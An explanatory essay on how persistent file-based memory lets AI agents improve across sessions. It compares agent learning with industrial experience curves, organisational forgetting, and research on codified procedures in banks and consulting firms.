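# How persistent memory lets AI agents improve from one operation to the next

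## What agent memory is and what it means for capability to compound

Persistent memory is information that an AI agent saves outside its underlying model and can read again when it starts new work. It usually consists of text files containing records of past conversations, notes, written procedures and sometimes small programs. With these files, an agent can get better at a job without any change to its model. *Towards Autonomous Memory Agents* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the practical reason for wanting this: retraining a model on its own experience is often too expensive, and many models are closed to outsiders or hard to update without damaging something else. It is harder to say how far the improvement can go. An agent might learn one useful trick and stay at that level, or it might use what it learned on one job to learn faster on the next.

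### Agents, sessions and forgetting

A large language model takes in text and produces a continuation, which depends on that text and on the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025) defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". The model outputs a request for an action, such as opening a file or running a search, receives the result, and then requests the next action. The software around the model, called the harness, carries out the actions, supplies instructions and selects the text the model receives. All of that text has to fit in the context window, the amount a model can take into account at one time, which is measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). A session is one continuous run of an agent.

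Using a model does not change its weights. Anything an agent learns during a session, such as that a certain command fails, exists only in the session's accumulated text, which the model works from at each step. When the session ends, the harness stops supplying that text. The next session starts with the same weights and a context window that is empty except for what the harness loads. *Memento-Skills* (2026), which describes an agent with a growing library of skills, calls agents limited in this way stateless, meaning that on a new task they can draw only on their trained weights and what fits in the context window.

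Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, imagines a debugging assistant that works on one large codebase for weeks. Every Monday it rediscovers the folder layout, rereads the same introductory file and retries the fix that crashed the software on Friday. A larger context window would delay forgetting within a session, but the assistant would still start the next session without what it had learned.

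### Four layers of memory

Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) splits memory into layers with different functions. A Korean summary of that article, *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), lists the layers as raw records, selected notes, linked pages on a topic, and a short text the agent reads at the start of a session. An agent that closes a company's accounts every month can illustrate all four.

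Raw transcripts hold every message, tool call and result in order. Suppose that in March the agent asks the bank's export tool for a whole quarter, gets a file with rows missing, and spends half an hour finding out that the tool cuts off any request longer than 31 days. The transcript contains all of this somewhere in several thousand lines, so it is complete but hard to use. In *Agentics*, the blogger theahura (2026) reported that letting agents search stored transcripts brought no benefit on software tasks, provided the agents had other sources of context. This is one company's experience with one kind of work, but the finding went against the company's own interest, since it had built a product around stored transcripts.

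A selected note records what the agent found and leaves out the search that led to it: "Bank export loses rows above 31 days. Request one month at a time. Checked against the March statement." The agent has to write the note before April's work arrives, so it has to guess what will matter later. 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of Anthropic's article, centres on this point. Notes can also generalise. In one of Du's examples, a user corrects a date format on three separate days, and the agent stores the single fact that this user prefers day, month, year.

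Organised pages group notes by subject. Pages that set out rules and procedures form a playbook. The accounting agent might keep a page called "Month-end close" that lists the 31-day rule as step two and links to a page on exchange rates and a script that compares totals. *Memento-Skills* goes further and stores each skill as a folder with a written specification, prompts and runnable code. Agents often build organised pages during consolidation, an offline review of old records that Anthropic calls dreaming.

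The last layer is a short text that the harness places in the context window at the start of every session. For the accounting agent, it could be two lines: "For month-end work, read the month-end page first. Post nothing until the totals match." The agent does not have to search for this text or know that it exists. But the text takes up room in every session, and a mistake in it reaches every session, so designers keep it small. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its main memory file, according to 机器之心. An example in Cloudflare's developer documentation gives the agent a block of 1,100 tokens for facts such as the programming language of the user's project, with a counter showing how full the block is.

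People write some of these files and agents write others. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Agent memory* warns against mixing the two without labeling which is which, because a convention that a project's maintainers have approved deserves more weight than something an agent inferred while working.

### What does not count as persistent memory

Anthropic's definition leaves out changes to the weights, learning within a single context, and compaction.

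Further training changes the model itself. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn on the job, separates the two kinds of change in one expression:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ is the model's weights, s is the state that the harness keeps, e is the new experience, and U is whatever procedure turns experience into an update. When the model is frozen, only s changes. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) uses "memory" more broadly, to include weights that keep changing after deployment. Memory in the narrower sense, s alone, is easier to edit, as the same paper points out. A person can open a file and correct or delete a line, whereas a lesson spread across the weights is hard to find and harder to remove.

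An agent can learn within a single context, but that learning is short-lived. If the accounting agent discovers the 31-day limit at ten o'clock and follows it at eleven, the discovery is stored only in the session's text and is lost when the session ends, unless the agent saves it somewhere else.

Compaction is the easiest to confuse with memory, since it also produces a written summary. When a conversation approaches the limit of the context window, the harness has the model summarise it and continues from the summary in a new window. Claude Code also includes the five files it opened most recently. Compaction is meant to let the model finish its current work, and each summary loses some information. Du imagines an agent with fifty exchanges a day whose user told it on the first day never to call the production database directly. A rare instruction like that may survive one round of summarising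 but be lost by the third.

*Context engineering* (Isabella He, 2026) contrasts compaction and memory using a research agent that compares animals used to study ageing. The agent has to read eight review documents, about 329,000 tokens in all. Compaction can help it get through the reading, but doesn't help the next session start from the finding that the killifish is the shortest-lived vertebrate. The agent must have written that finding to a file that outlasts the session. Taking notes is not always enough, since the agent also has a note-taking tool whose notes are lost when the session closes. By the same test, a compaction summary would be persistent memory if the harness saved it and loaded it into next week's session.

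### The loop that changes behaviour

Before April's close, the accounting agent searches its memory for entries that bear on the task and brings them into the context window. It does the work with those entries in view. Then comes feedback: the totals match or they do not, or a person corrects a figure. From the attempt and the feedback the agent extracts a lesson, and it updates the memory by adding an entry, merging two, correcting one or deleting one. May's close starts from the altered memory. Wu and colleagues write the last two steps as

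Mₜ₊₁ = Update(Mₜ, E(qₜ, yₜ, rₜ))

where Mₜ is the memory before task t, q the task, y the agent's attempt, r the feedback and E the extraction. The memory after a task is the memory before it, updated with what the agent extracted from that task. The weights appear nowhere in the update.

Agent memory can be as simple as a directory of files. In the product described in Anthropic's *Memory tool* documentation, the system automatically adds an instruction to check the memory directory before doing anything else. The model then requests file operations (view, create, replace text, insert, delete, rename), and the developer's software carries them out. For software projects that span several sessions, the documentation advises that the agent update a progress log before each session ends and mark a feature as complete only after an end-to-end check, since the next session would otherwise start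 from a false record.

Extracting lessons is error-prone because an agent that reflects on a failure without a correct solution to compare it with often blames the wrong cause, as Wu and colleagues point out. Their system therefore looks for a correct solution before it extracts a lesson. It tries a stronger model, then the same model with tools, and as a last resort a human expert, though in the experiments another model played the expert. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes how a wrong lesson can lead to more wrong lessons, because a stored rule influences what the agent does and the record of what it did becomes material for new rules.

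It may seem odd that an agent's conduct can change when its model does not. The explanation lies in the difference between a model and a policy, which in reinforcement learning means the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. *Memento-Skills* writes the policy of an agent with memory as

π(a | s, Mₜ) = Σ μ(c | s, Mₜ) · p(a | s, c)

The sum runs over the entries c in memory. The first factor, μ, is the chance that the agent retrieves entry c in situation s. The second, p, is the chance that the model takes action a when given that entry.

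As a hypothetical example, suppose the model correctly asks the bank for a single month 10% of the time with no relevant note, and 95% of the time with the export note in its window. If retrieval finds the note in 80% of cases and returns something useless in the rest, the agent asks correctly in 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 10% = 78% of cases. The model has not changed, so the rise from 10% to 78% comes from the memory. An index that always found the note would raise the figure to 95%. Further improvement would require a better note or a better model, and some tasks may be beyond the model whatever notes it reads.

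### A step, a plateau and compounding

*Persistent Memory and Iterative Improvement in an LLM Agent for Chinese-Character Drawing* (2026) opens with a recurring claim in AI research that memory an agent can keep updating should allow open-ended improvement. To test this, researchers run the same agent on the same tasks with access to what it learned on earlier tasks (stateful) and without it (stateless). The gain is the stateful score minus the stateless score. A positive gain shows that memory helped, but not whether the benefit grows over successive tasks.

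An agent without memory might need 100 minutes for each of ten similar tasks. With memory, that time could fall in three ways. In the first case, the agent learns one thing on the first task, such as where the files are, and needs 70 minutes for each later task. In the second, the time above a 60-minute minimum halves with each task. In the third, every task takes 10% less time than the one before.

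| Task | No memory | Single step | Levelling off | 10% cut each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| 3 | 100 | 70 | 70 | 81 |
| 5 | 100 | 70 | 62.5 | 65.6 |
| 6 | 100 | 70 | 61.3 | 59.0 |
| 10 | 100 | 70 | 60.1 | 38.7 |
| All ten | 1,000 | 730 | 680 | 651 |

The agent that ends up far ahead is the slowest of the three learners on the second, third and fourth tasks and takes the lead only on the sixth, so it would rank last in an experiment that stopped after three tasks.

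Strictly, compounding means that what an agent learned earlier causes it to learn more later, or to learn with less effort. It is usually pictured as a constant percentage cut in effort, as with compound interest, but that rate is hard to sustain because an agent tends to find the easiest improvements first. (Wright's law, the classic experience curve of manufacturing, is less demanding, since unit cost falls by a fixed percentage only with each doubling of total output.) Suppose the accounting agent writes the script that compares totals, which cuts the time needed to check a guess about a missing payment from twenty minutes to one. The agent can then test more guesses, and so learn more, in every later month. *Continual Learning Exam* makes the same distinction between accumulating knowledge of a task and improving the process that acquires the knowledge. In its notation, a revised procedure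 for learning or checking becomes part of the saved state s, and so changes the next update U.

Task time cannot keep falling by 10% with every task. At that rate the 45th task would take less than a minute, and the agent still has to read its instructions. Memory can also limit improvement well before the work does. Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, cites an agent framework that had stored a rule for every recurring puzzle but selected only six entries before each task, so it retrieved the right rule on 40 of the 154 occasions when one was available. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* draws curves that flatten when storage and reading capacity stay fixed and keep rising when both grow together. These curves are theoretical illustrations and do not show that any existing agent improves this way.

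A falling line on a chart isn't enough to tell the three shapes apart, because tasks may get easier or someone may switch to a newer model halfway through. Lorica's solution is to run an identical agent whose memory is wiped between tasks. Comparing the two agents at every point in a long sequence gives a curve of gains instead of a single number. On that curve, a single step appears as a gain that jumps once and stays flat, and a plateau as a gain that rises by less and less. The comparison should also include the resources used to write, review and read the memory, since an agent that saves ten minutes on a task but spends fifteen maintaining its memory has lost five minutes overall.

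The choice of tasks matters as much. Lorica notes that remembering a tested procedure can make a familiar job take less work without making the agent better at an unfamiliar one. A rule that helps with one kind of job can also get in the way of another. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) therefore measures each update's effect on both the family of tasks that prompted it and the other families, through the whole sequence.

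Even a long, steep, properly controlled curve would not prove compounding, because a series of separate lucky lessons could produce the same curve. A more direct test would save copies of the memory after, say, one, five and ten tasks, give each copy to the same agent, and have it learn a new kind of work with each one. If earlier learning helps later learning, the agent should improve faster with the ten-task memory, not just start from a better position.

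Performance can also fall over a long sequence of tasks. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) tracked teams of agents over successive tasks. With DeepSeek-v3.2, one memory design's results stayed above zero for most of the sequence, while those of two others were well below zero by the end. The process that accumulates lessons also accumulates mistakes, and *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) found that small errors compounded as agents rewrote their own notes.

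## Experience curves in factories and firms

For nearly a century, engineers and economists have studied how organisations improve with repetition. They call it learning by doing when a plant does a job more cheaply or accurately because it has done that job many times. Their records cover hundreds of units and several years, long enough to show what happens to the improvement when work slows down or the product changes.

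### Wright's law

In 1936 Theodore Wright, an engineer at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, published an article called "Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes". Wright had noticed that an airplane took less labour, material and overhead as the plant built more of the same model. The usual form of the relationship is a power law:

Cₙ = C₁ · n⁻ᵇ

C₁ is the cost of the first unit, Cₙ is the cost of unit n, and b sets how steeply costs fall. Every doubling of n multiplies the unit cost by 2⁻ᵇ, whether the plant goes from one airplane to two or from 500 to 1,000. *Learning and Forgetting* (Benkard, 2000) reports that Wright's estimates led engineers to adopt a 20% cut per doubling as the standard figure. Engineers call this an "80% curve" because each doubling multiplies the cost by 0.8, which makes b about 0.32. If the first airplane costs 100, the second costs 80, the fourth 64 and the eighth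 51.

Improvement on such a curve never stops, but it soon slows. The tenth unit costs 48 and the hundredth 23, and by then each further unit lowers the cost by only about a third of one per cent. To cut the cost by another 20%, the plant must double the total number of units it has built. Wright's law therefore describes steady gains that do not compound in the strict sense.

When comparing published curves, it matters whether they track the average cost of all units built so far or the cost of the latest unit. *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, a review of later work, explains that Wright's hypothesis concerned the average labour cost of all the airplanes built so far. If the first airplane costs 100 and the average of the first two is 80, the second costs 60. In a long run, both measures fall by 20% each time the total number built doubles, but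 the latest unit costs about two-thirds of the running average.

Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, notes that psychologists had used the idea of a learning curve for individuals since the start of the twentieth century, but that Wright took care not to apply the label to a factory. He also notes that Wright proposed three explanations for the fall in cost. The curve describes a regularity in cost data and does not identify its cause.

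### Forgetting

Wright's formula gives every past unit the same weight, however long ago the plant built it. Benkard doubts this holds for Boeing. If it did, the 747s built in the early 1970s would affect present costs as much as those built in the early 1990s, though few of the workers who built the earlier planes can still be there.

The best-known test of the assumption used data from American shipyards that built large numbers of one standard cargo vessel, the Liberty ship, during the Second World War. In *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) concluded that knowledge gained in production was lost quickly, and that total past output greatly overstated how much of it lasted. They estimated that yards retained roughly 75% of it each month, which would leave about 3% after a year without production. Yards that opened later benefited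 from existing knowledge and started out more productive than the early ones had, but once a yard was building ships, it gained no visible benefit from what the others were learning.

Their model treats experience as a stock that leaks. In Benkard's notation it is

Eₜ = δ · Eₜ₋₁ + qₜ₋₁

where E is the stock of experience, δ is the fraction that survives from one period to the next, and q is the number of units the plant built in the period before. Cost then depends on E, where Wright's law would use the total number of units. Suppose a plant builds one unit per period, starts with a stock of one and follows an 80% curve.

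| Period | Stock, nothing forgotten | Cost | Stock, 75% kept | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 2 | 2 | 80 | 1.75 | 84 |
| 4 | 4 | 64 | 2.73 | 72 |
| 8 | 8 | 51 | 3.60 | 66 |
| 16 | 16 | 41 | 3.96 | 64 |

The forgetful plant's stock stops growing at four units, because at that level it loses one unit each period and gains one. Its cost never falls below 64, a level the other plant reaches in the fourth period. In general, the ceiling is q / (1 − δ), so it depends on both the pace of work and retention. Producing two units per period would raise the ceiling to eight and lower the cost to 51. If the plant stood idle for four periods, its stock would shrink from four to about 1.3 and its cost would rise to 93.

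Steady production makes forgetting hard to detect. Benkard points out that data from a military contract with steady output could fit either a 20% learning rate with no forgetting or a 25% rate with 5% forgetting. To tell the two apart, a researcher needs data from a producer whose output rose and fell.

Lockheed built 250 L-1011 airliners between 1970 and 1984, in a market so unstable that yearly output ranged from 4 to 42. Benkard obtained the company's count of direct labour hours for nearly every plane. Hours per plane fell along an ordinary learning curve until plane 112, which took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first, and then rose. Wright's law fitted the first 112 planes well but the whole series badly. Adding a parameter for forgetting cut the squared error from 12.9 to 2.9, and the best estimate was that Lockheed retained 96% of its experience from one month to the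 next, or 61% over a year. At that rate the stock of experience can never exceed 25 months of output.

Benkard also tested other explanations for the rise. A strike at the end of 1977 came too early to explain the second peak in hours, which occurred more than two years later, with plane 181. If Lockheed had been keeping idle workers on its payroll, hours per plane should have peaked when output was lowest, but they peaked when output was high. The model also implies that a firm learns more from the same number of units if it builds them close together. In Benkard's simulation, building one aircraft model at 40 planes a year instead of 20 reduced average labour per plane by 13%, whereas under Wright's law the pace would have made no difference.

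Other economists dispute how much these organisations forgot. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, Thompson (2007) rebuilt the shipyard data from primary records in the National Archives and allowed for changes in the mix of ships. The new estimates of the rate of forgetting were far smaller than the published ones, and the rate may be zero. The 75% figure therefore helps explain the model but is a poor guide to how much the shipyards forgot.

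In *Organizational and individual learning and forgetting*, Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski dispute the L-1011 evidence of forgetting. They argue that studies without inside knowledge of a firm leave out important variables and so overestimate the rate of forgetting. The Minneapolis Fed's article *Is forgetting a problem* describes their evidence from strikes at Lockheed and at the maker of the MD-80 airliner. Workers were away and could forget, while supervisors and managers stayed and filled in on the production line. Costs rose slightly around each strike and soon returned to normal, which suggests that managers held enough of the knowledge to restore it.

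This evidence conflicts with Benkard's less than it first appears to. If a firm retains 96% of its experience each month, it would still have 88% after a complete three-month stop, and on Benkard's estimates that loss would raise labour per plane by about 8%. A slight, temporary rise after a strike is therefore roughly what the forgetting model predicts too. But a short strike cannot show how the years of low output and reshuffled staff before the L-1011's second peak affected the firm's knowledge.

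### Where the knowledge was held

Benkard explains Lockheed's losses by arguing that the knowledge was held by its workers. Building an airliner takes a lot of manual labour, and a single assembly could occupy a worker for up to four weeks, so workers repeated some tasks only rarely. A union agreement made things worse by letting senior workers move into better jobs as these opened and displace junior colleagues during layoffs. Filling one vacancy could move as many as ten people into different jobs, and each then needed retraining. This account is plausible, and industry executives supported it in conversation, but the labour-hour data cannot separate what individuals forgot from what the firm lost when they left or changed jobs.

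Lockheed's experience was also specific to the product. In 1978 the company introduced a version with a shorter fuselage, two fewer doors and a different cargo layout, and built it in the same plants as the original. Benkard estimates that only about 70% of the experience carried over. The first plane of the new type needed about 25% more labour than another of the old type would have. Splitting production equally between the two would have kept labour about 11% higher on both while the split lasted.

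Pizza shops lost knowledge even faster. For *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations* (1995), Darr, Argote and Epple followed 36 stores in southwestern Pennsylvania week by week for a year and a half. The stores belonged to one franchise but had ten different owners. Unit costs fell with experience, but less than half of the knowledge a store had at the start of a month remained at the end. That limits the knowledge a store could accumulate to the equivalent of about six weeks of output. Knowledge passed between stores with the same owner but not between stores with different owners. High staff turnover is a likely reason for the rapid loss, though the study did not focus on where in a store the knowledge was held.

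A car plant gives the clearest case of knowledge outside people's heads. Levitt, List and Syverson (2013), in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, used detailed records from a large manufacturer's assembly plant to trace learning through hundreds of processes along the line. Workers were important in acquiring the knowledge, but most of it did not stay with them. Levitt and colleagues connect this to the plant's systems for measuring and improving productivity. For example, a worker notices that a door seal keeps slipping, the plant records the fault and changes the step, and the next person to do that job benefits without having met the problem. When the plant started a second shift some weeks after the first, the new crew began at about the defect rate the first had reached.

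Even a plant that learns in this way has to learn again when its product changes. In *Organizational Responses to Product Cycles*, Adhvaryu, Bassi and colleagues (2023) used daily data from a leading car manufacturer and found that defects per vehicle jump when a new model reaches the line. The firm's stored solutions covered the old model, so it needed people who could find solutions for the new one. It trained staff in problem-solving and promoted lower and middle-level employees to deal with the harder faults.

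### Other explanations for a falling curve

All of these studies infer learning from a fall in cost or defects, and other processes can produce the same fall.

Investment is the most obvious alternative explanation for falling costs. Jovanovic and Nyarko (1995) accept that much apparent learning by doing comes from costly spending at the start of a new process, when a firm trains its workforce, assigns extra engineers and gets its equipment running. This spending raises productivity long afterwards, so on a chart of cost against output, gains that the firm paid for look like the result of practice. Thompson showed in 2001 that the Liberty shipyards kept installing equipment during the war, and that the estimated effect of learning shrinks considerably once the calculation includes this equipment.

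Jovanovic and Nyarko still think learning by doing is very important, because it appears in so many industries and even more experiments. The gains range from a few per cent in some individual tasks to tenfold in group work such as assembling airframes. Lockheed's production of the L-1011 supports this view, since the company used the same plants throughout and made few significant changes to its process after production began. Executives told Benkard that they avoided even changes meant to improve efficiency, because these upset workers' routines.

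The effect of time is harder to rule out. Suppose costs fall by 20% a year because suppliers invent better materials, and a plant's total output happens to double every year. The plant's costs will form a perfect 80% curve when plotted against total output, even though none of the savings came from learning at the plant. If total output grows as n = eᵍᵗ and cost falls as C = e⁻ᵐᵗ, then C = n⁻ᵐᐟᵍ, which is Wright's law with b = m/g. Lower costs can also cause higher output, since a cheaper product sells more. These problems matter for public policy because, as Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer observe, governments have often supported an industry on the theory that extra production will lower its costs.

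One way to separate the effects of experience and time is to look for cases in which output and time did not move together. Wartime procurement is such a case, because governments decided how much to buy for military reasons. Lafond and colleagues studied American production in the Second World War and attributed the fall in costs about equally to experience and to a trend over time. When Benkard added calendar time to the plain learning model for the airliner data, the result implied that Lockheed's technology was getting worse every year, which made no sense. In the model with forgetting, time had almost no effect. General technical progress also doesn't easily explain why hours per plane rose.

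A third problem comes from averaging. A smooth curve for a whole plant may describe nobody who works there. Imagine a thousand workers, each of whom has one shortcut to discover. Before finding it a worker loses an hour on every unit, and afterwards none, so each individual record is a single step. Some workers are quick to find such things and others slow. If a worker's rate of discovery is r, the chance of still not having found the shortcut after n units is e⁻ʳⁿ. If the rates themselves follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/λ, the average time lost is

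∫ e⁻ʳⁿ · λe⁻λʳ dr = λ / (λ + n)

with the integral running over all positive values of r. With λ = 10, the average loss falls to half an hour after 10 units, a tenth of an hour after 90 and a hundredth after 990. For large n this is a power law, although every worker's record contains one jump and nothing else. The quick workers make their discoveries early and the average is left to depend on the slow ones, so the curve flattens.

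This averaging doesn't matter for forecasting the plant's costs, because the plant pays the average. Benkard ran a version of the airliner model in which workers sometimes learned from a task and sometimes did not, and the estimates barely changed, since each plane combines so many tasks that the random differences average out. But it is a mistake to read the plant's curve as a description of how any one worker learns, and the same mistake is easy to make with agents. A chart that averages a thousand agents could show smooth, continuing improvement even if each one learned a single trick and stopped.

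### What carries over to agents

Benkard distinguishes two ways a plant can learn. In chemical works and chip factories, engineers study the output and keep making small changes to the process. In aircraft plants and shipyards, workers get better at their tasks by repeating them. An agent with a fixed model can learn only in the first way, because repetition does not change its weights. The car plant is therefore a closer comparison than Lockheed's assembly line.

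Storing knowledge in files avoids several of the losses in these studies. The knowledge remains when a worker resigns or moves to a better job under a union agreement, and files can be copied exactly, so one agent's notes can reach a thousand others the same afternoon. The pizza store results suggest that notes will still spread only among agents with the same owner. A company may share a playbook among all its own agents but have good reasons to keep it from a competitor's.

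An agent can keep every note it writes and still lose useful knowledge, because notes go out of date. A note about how a bank's export tool behaves, for example, becomes wrong when the bank changes the tool. The forgetting model applies here too, with δ as the share of notes that remain true from month to month and a changing world in place of departing staff. If an agent writes ten correct notes a month, and 4% of the notes that are still true go out of date each month, then after ten years it has 1,200 notes, of which about 250 are still true. A welder who leaves Lockheed takes the experience away, but the 950 outdated notes remain in the directory, and the agent may follow them. Experiments with stale notes have examined this danger directly. An agent therefore has to remove outdated notes as well as add new ones, and the work of finding them grows with the size of the store.

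Agents probably also lose some of the benefit of experience when their work changes, as happened in manufacturing when the product changed. Although the two versions of the L-1011 had much in common, 30% of the experience did not transfer between them. An agent that moves from one company's software to another's may still be able to use its general procedures, but not its knowledge of file locations, naming habits and faults, which had saved it the most time. Benkard's estimate that 70% of experience transferred is for airliners, and none of these studies estimates b or δ for agents.

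Agents, like factories, can improve for reasons other than experience. Developers may improve the harness between tasks, which is a form of investment, or adopt a newer model, which brings in progress from outside. Nobody could rebuild the 112th L-1011 with a workforce that had forgotten the first 111, but researchers can compare an agent with one whose memory they have wiped.

The car plant's knowledge outlasted the workers who found it, but the plant also had people who measured defects every day and made sure that workers kept following the improved steps. An agent's notes may have no such support, so the comparison may not fully hold. Studies of manuals and checklists are a better test of how much written instructions can do without that support.

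## When written procedures improve performance and when they do not

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people can use but have not put into words. Codified knowledge has been recorded in a form that others can follow, such as a manual, a checklist or a computer program. When a bank buys a branch, a manager's sense of which employees are about to resign is tacit, while a list of steps for moving the branch's accounts to a new computer system is codified. People usually rely on both and often can't tell which produced a good result. An agent with a fixed model keeps only what it writes down, so the most useful studies for understanding agents separate the effect of written procedures from that of experience.

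### The cost of writing and the cost of reading

A written procedure takes a lot of work to write but almost none to copy. If a manual takes 40 hours to write and one hour to read, and saves three hours of work each time someone reads and uses it, each use gains two hours, and 20 uses make up for the time spent writing it. But if readers need three hours to understand it, they save no time overall, and the 40 hours are never recovered, however many people use it.

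*The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* (Cowan, David and Foray, 2000) explains this difference between readers with the idea of a codebook, meaning the vocabulary and background knowledge that a text assumes. A page of chemical formulas is codified knowledge for a chemist but meaningless to most other people. The paper also describes groups whose members learned the codebook so well that nobody consults it any more. An outsider may conclude that such a group works by intuition, although its practices are based on written rules.

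Training gives a language model a very broad vocabulary, but that vocabulary doesn't include the private terms of one workplace. If an agent writes "apply the usual fix to the Henderson file", the instruction may be clear for the rest of that session but useless in the next one.

### Experience, discussion and writing

Zollo and Winter, in *From Organizational Routines to Dynamic Capabilities*, describe three ways for an organisation to get better at a task. Its people can gain experience by repeating the task, compare views on what worked, or write down their conclusions. Writing takes the most effort because they have to agree on a text and keep it up to date. A formal procedure also makes an organisation slower to change.

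Zollo and Winter mainly argue that writing has the greatest advantage over experience alone when a task is rare, when it varies from one occasion to the next, or when its results are hard to trace to particular actions. If people last did a task three years ago, they won't remember how they did it. When cases vary, people easily apply a lesson where it doesn't fit, and they need deliberate analysis to find out which differences matter. Most firms, they say, do the reverse and write procedures for frequent, uniform tasks. For example, a bank will write detailed instructions for opening an account but none for buying another bank.

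This claim seems to conflict with the calculation for the 40-hour manual, which favours writing manuals for tasks that come up often. Zollo and Winter acknowledge the tension in a footnote. They argue that much of the benefit goes to the writers, who have to expose their assumptions and work out what caused what. A manual for a rare task can therefore be worth the effort even if hardly anyone opens it, because its writers understand the task better.

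That part of the argument does not apply to agents, which keep only the note itself. An agent benefits from a note only by reading it later, so the number of future uses matters more than it does for a firm. However, an agent also needs notes about frequent work that a person would remember.

Firms can choose whether to write down what they learn. Zollo and Winter compare how Hewlett-Packard and Corning learned to manage alliances with other companies. Hewlett-Packard built a database of its past alliances, required a written post-mortem for each, distilled the lessons into a 400-page binder and ran workshops on it. Corning chose not to write its practices down and relied on experience and apprenticeship. Both companies seem to have done well, although Corning's method left it more exposed when people resigned.

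### Bank acquisitions

Zollo and Winter expect written procedures to help with tasks like buying another bank, because acquisitions are infrequent, differ from one another, and take years to show financial results. In *Deliberate learning in corporate acquisitions* (2004), Zollo and Singh studied 228 acquisitions in the American banking industry. Codifying the experience of earlier acquisitions in manuals, systems and other tools strongly improved the performance of acquisitions, whereas accumulated experience had no such effect.

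Codification helped more when the buyer merged the acquired bank more fully into its own operations. Fuller merging itself also improved performance, while replacing the acquired bank's top managers reduced performance.

Zollo (1998), in *Knowledge Codification, Process Routinization, and the Creation of Organizational Capabilities*, a dissertation that Singh supervised, shows in detail how a study can measure these things. It covers 51 bank holding companies and 577 completed acquisitions. A bank's experience is the number of acquisitions it had made before the one in question. Its codification score is the number of manuals and computer models it had in the year of the deal, divided by the number it had at the time of the survey. Performance is the change in the buyer's return on assets (ROA), meaning profit as a percentage of assets, relative to other banks in its region:

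(ROA of buyer − regional average), three years after − (ROA of buyer − regional average), one year before

If a buyer earned 1.0% when its region averaged 0.9%, and later earned 1.3% when the region averaged 1.1%, the acquisition scores 0.1 percentage points because the buyer's lead over its region grew from 0.1 to 0.2 points. Subtracting the regional average keeps a general boom in banking from being mistaken for skill.

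Many of the banks had either experience or codification without the other, so the two could have separate effects. The correlation between them was only about 0.3. Some banks with a handful of deals had as many manuals as others with several times the experience. Nearly 92% of the banks had a checklist of what to examine before a purchase, but only about 40% had a manual explaining how to examine it.

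The dissertation also shows why the effect of manuals is hard to isolate. Under its measure, every bank's score rises towards 100% as the survey date approaches, so deals with high scores tend to be recent. The score correlated at 0.67 with whether the deal took place after deregulation. Some of the apparent effect of manuals could therefore come from other things that improved over those years. Banks also chose whether to write manuals, and a well-run bank may both write more of them and handle mergers better for other reasons.

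*The Impact of Knowledge Codification, Experience Trajectories and Integration Strategies*, an earlier analysis of 183 bank acquisitions, found that experience improved performance when a bank's past deals were very similar to one another. Codification helped when the buyer intended to merge the two banks closely, which is the more complex job. The 2004 study found no effect of experience on average, but its average covers banks with very different histories.

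### Consulting teams

*When Using Knowledge Can Hurt Performance* (Haas and Hansen, 2005) found almost the opposite result for written knowledge among management consultants. The study covered 182 sales proposals at a large firm it calls Centra, which had spent heavily on an electronic library of industry analyses, past presentations, price schedules and best practices. Team leaders rated how much their teams had used these documents and recorded how many hours of help their teams had received from colleagues outside the team. The outcome measure was whether the client signed a letter of intent.

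Centra won 84% of the contracts it bid on alone and 44% of the 102 where it had competitors. In these competitive bids, teams that used more documents were less likely to win, and advice from colleagues made no difference on average. But the effects of documents and advice both depended on the situation, which Haas and Hansen illustrate with teams well above or below average in experience and number of competitors.

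| Team | Few competitors | Many competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | Documents help, advice helps | Documents hurt, advice helps |
| Experienced | Documents hurt, advice hurts | Documents hurt badly, advice helps |

Haas and Hansen attribute the losses to the time a team spends finding documents, reading them and reworking them for the client, which leaves less time for the client's own problem. An experienced team learns little from the documents in return. When many firms bid, using documents also hurts a team because rival firms have similar ones, so the client receives several proposals that look alike.

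Their statistical model implies very large effects. With the number of competitors at its average, one standard deviation more document use changes the log-odds of winning by

−3.71 − 1.35 × E

where E is the team's experience in standard deviations above the mean. For a team of average experience that would otherwise have had an even chance, the probability of winning falls from 50% to about 2%. For a very inexperienced team, with E = −2, it falls to about 27%. Effects of this size are hard to believe as exact estimates, since the model fits more than a dozen variables to 102 bids. The direction is more credible than the magnitude.

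Teams in trouble may also have searched the library harder, in which case heavy document use would be a symptom of a weak bid. Haas and Hansen tried to control for this by including the leader's sales record, team size, the firm's existing ties to the client and several other factors. They also checked whether leaders who knew they had lost were blaming the documents, and found that leaders whose bids were still undecided reported similar levels of use. These checks make the alternative explanations less likely, but only an experiment could exclude them.

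In a follow-up, Haas and Hansen (2007) again used data on 182 sales teams at a consulting company, this time looking at several aspects of their work. According to the summary quoted in The Cynefin Co's *A bit of a stir in the KM community*, documents saved time but did not raise the quality of the work or make the team look more competent to clients. Personal advice raised quality and made the team look more competent, but did not save time.

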